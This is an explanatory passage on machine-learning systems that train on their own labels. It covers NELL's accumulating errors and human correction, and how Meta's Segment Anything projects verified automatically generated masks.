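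Web pages could also mislead NELL directly. In the discussion thread *Regarding the twitter interface* (2011), a message from the team describes pages that list common misspellings of a popular word to attract search engines. The component that used lists treated the misspellings as different things of the same type, so many spellings of "pregnancy" entered NELL's collection of medical conditions.

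### Using categories to catch contradictions

NELL's main defence was to learn many categories at once and have them constrain one another, which the team called coupling. Once NELL had accepted Boston as a city, it could not also accept it as a scientist, and "Boston" served as a counterexample when the components learned to recognise scientists. Each relation also required certain types, so a fact about who plays for whom needed an athlete and a team.

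Mitchell and colleagues report a comparison over ten iterations, with 44 categories and 27 relations. The coupled version combined evidence from text and from web-page structure.

| Version | Correct category facts | Correct relation facts |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns alone, uncoupled | 41% | 69% |
| Web-page structure alone, uncoupled | 59% | 91% |
| Coupled | 90% | 95% |

Unlike the record of the 67-day run, this is a controlled comparison, and it shows a large gain for categories. It doesn't separate the effect of the constraints from the effect of using two kinds of evidence. Ten iterations are also too few to show whether coupling prevents a slow decline, and the 67-day run was coupled throughout.

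Coupling catches a mistake only if the wrong fact contradicts something already in NELL. NELL apparently had no category that ruled out browser cookies as baked goods. Carlson and colleagues blame the errors in product types partly on a weak constraint, because the second phrase only had to be an "item". They suggest that a narrower category would have excluded more errors.

### Five minutes of correction per category

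NELL ran for about six months with almost no human correction, though people approved the rules it used to infer relations. According to the project's own summary, reproduced by History of Information, about three quarters of the categories and relations were 90% to 99% accurate, but many of the rest were only 25% to 60% accurate. Overall, 71% of about a third of a million beliefs were correct. In June 2010 the team began spending about five minutes on each category and relation every few weeks, labelling the most blatant errors. A spot test in July put accuracy at about 87%.

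The first review of NELL covered 182 categories and relations at five minutes each, or about 15 hours in total. Mitchell and colleagues report that 45 of them needed major corrections. For these, reviewers could delete everything NELL had added after a chosen iteration and label some counterexamples.

Deleting wrong beliefs could by itself explain the improvement. NELL had 333,000 beliefs, 71% of them correct, so removing about 61,000 wrong ones would raise accuracy to 87% even if the program learned nothing. The counterexamples probably also helped NELL's later learning, but the July figure doesn't measure that effect.

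Troutner (2011), a member of the public, proposed the missing control in *Thoughts on Watson?*, a thread on the NELL project's discussion list. The proposal was to copy the knowledge base, let volunteers correct one copy and compare the two after a few months. Bryan Kisiel of the NELL team replied that the team couldn't keep up with watching for errors and wanted NELL to work out which questions to ask people.

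To catch confident errors, a system would have to ask people about labels it is already sure of, which uncertainty sampling rarely does. Carlson and colleagues suggest asking about suspicious text patterns instead of single facts. For example, the pattern "X are enabled in" occurs with very few baked goods, which is a warning sign even when confidence is high. One answer about such a pattern could prevent many wrong beliefs.

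By July 2017, NELL held about 117 million beliefs, 3.8 million of them with high confidence. Over the first 802 iterations, people contributed about 85,000 corrections, or 2.4 a month for each category or relation. The team also retrained NELL on its stored beliefs from 12 points between 2010 and 2016 and judged about 11,000 of the resulting predictions. Accuracy rose over those years, but the earliest point, iteration 166, came after people had begun reviewing its beliefs, so the rise doesn't show how NELL would have done without correction. NELL also kept making some errors, such as treating phrases ending in "layer", like "cloud layer", as positions in sports teams.

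### The Segment Anything data engine

Meta's Segment Anything models outline objects in images and, in later versions, videos. An outline that marks which pixels belong to an object is called a mask. *Segment Anything* (2023) describes how the first model, SAM, helped to produce its own training data in three stages, which the project calls a data engine:

| Stage | Who made the masks | Images | Masks | Human time per mask |
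|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted manual | People, by clicking on objects while SAM drew the outline | 120,000 | 4.3 million | 34 seconds, falling to 14 |
| Semi-automatic | SAM for objects it was confident about, people for the rest | 180,000 | 5.9 million | 34 seconds |
| Fully automatic | SAM alone | 11 million | 1.1 billion | None |

In the second stage, people labelled the objects that SAM had missed. These were harder, so the time per mask rose again. This division of work resembles active learning with self-labelling.

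In the last stage, SAM proposed masks for the object at each point in a grid of 1,024 points on each image. The system kept a mask if SAM predicted it was accurate and if its outline hardly changed when the cut-off for including a pixel moved slightly up or down. SAM made 99.1% of all the masks without human involvement.

To check the masks, the team had professional annotators correct all of the masks, about 50,000, in a random sample of 500 images. It then compared each original with its corrected version by dividing the area they shared by the total area they covered. This ratio was above 90% for 94% of the masks and above 75% for 97%. In earlier studies, two people's masks of the same object typically scored 85% to 91%.

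The check probably overstates SAM's accuracy somewhat. The annotators started from SAM's masks and edited them with SAM's help, so they may have left small errors that they would not have made drawing from scratch. The figures also exclude objects that SAM missed, because the annotators worked only on existing masks. Even so, gross errors were rare. If 3% of all the masks were as poor as the worst 3% in the sample, about 33 million would be seriously wrong, but more than a billion would be usable.

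Adding the data from each stage, including the automatic masks, improved the model on 23 test datasets. A model trained only on automatic masks scored about half a point lower than one trained on all the data, with the human-assisted masks repeated ten times. The released dataset therefore contains only automatic masks.

SAM had advantages over NELL. The team retrained SAM 11 times during the two stages in which people worked on the masks, before it labelled images alone. The final model trained once on the labels it then produced, whereas NELL retrained on its own beliefs 66 times in its first 67 days. SAM's masks also carry no names, so it could not label a plant as a vase, and the edge of an object is usually visible in the image.

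### Checking divided between people and AI

Video needs more labelling, because the masks must follow an object from frame to frame. *SAM 2* (2024) calls such a sequence of masks a masklet. Annotators first used the original SAM to draw masks in every frame, which took 37.8 seconds per frame. With the final version of SAM 2, they corrected its output only where needed, and the time fell to 4.5 seconds per frame. In a controlled test, 89% of the masks made this way closely matched those from the slower method. All the masks of large objects matched, but only 73% of the masks of small objects did.

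SAM 2 also generated masklets by itself, which make up 451,700 of the 642,600 in the published dataset, or 70%. Unlike the masks in the first dataset, every one went to a separate group of annotators, who judged whether it followed the object correctly. Satisfactory masklets entered the dataset, and annotators corrected a sample of the unsatisfactory ones. People therefore labelled cases where the model had failed, including any on which it had been confident.

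The automatic masklets raised SAM 2's score only slightly, from 62.5 to 63.2 on the project's own validation videos and from 71.2 to 71.5 on nine other benchmarks. The comparison has no run with unchecked masklets, so it doesn't show how much harm the checking prevented. The team labelled its own validation and test videos with the slow method, without SAM 2, which kept the model's errors out of those labels.

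The third version, SAM 3, finds every object that matches a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus". *SAM 3* (2026) reports a dataset with four million different phrases and 52 million masks. A label can now be wrong because the outline is poor, the object doesn't match the phrase or the model missed a matching object. People and AI verifiers check the masks and look for missing objects. Masks that pass need no further work, so human annotators concentrate on fixing the failures. According to Voxel51's *What SAM 3 Means for Data Annotation*, the AI verifiers were adapted versions of Meta's Llama language models. The project also built a synthetic dataset with 1.4 billion masks.

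With AI verifiers, a project can check far more labels, but the verifiers may make the same mistakes as the labelling model. Meta's *segment anything model 3* reports that SAM 3 performed twice as well as existing systems on the project's own benchmark. This result shows that the dataset as a whole was useful, but not how many wrong masks the verifiers accepted.

Some projects replace the human check with physical evidence. In *Object Concepts Emerge from Motion*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude from the Segment Anything projects that scaling up pseudo-labels requires some form of verification. Their system groups pixels that move together between video frames and uses the groups as masks. It first labelled 195 million frames with clear motion, taken from 7,163 hours of video. A model trained on these labels then proposed masks for frames with less clear motion, and the system checked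 and refined them against the remaining motion evidence, bringing the total to 421 million frames. Like the repeated scans of quartz particles, this evidence comes from outside the model, but it is less useful when two objects move together, such as a rider and a bicycle.

### Few public records of failure

NELL is unusual because its developers published both its falling accuracy and the mistakes behind it. There are few public records like this, and companies rarely publish audits of their labels. The documentation for SageMaker's auto-labelling, for example, gives the service's target accuracy. The Segment Anything papers are more open, but they describe projects that succeeded. Companies have little reason to publish a paper about a model that got worse after training on its own labels.

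Few records exist, but the practice may still be common. Voxel51 cites a survey of 709 practitioners in which 51% of teams used models to help with labelling, as did 70% of teams with models in production. Voxel51 sells software for managing image data, so it benefits from the trend. The figures include teams that review the model's suggestions, so they don't show how many teams train on unchecked pseudo-labels.

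Even a company that wanted to report such a failure might struggle to trace its cause. A drop in accuracy after retraining could come from wrong pseudo-labels, a change in the incoming data or a software fault. Carlson and colleagues could explain the "persistent cookies" error because NELL stored the evidence for each belief. A company would need similar records of which model produced each label, with what confidence and in which round. It would also need to keep a model trained without the pseudo-labels for comparison.
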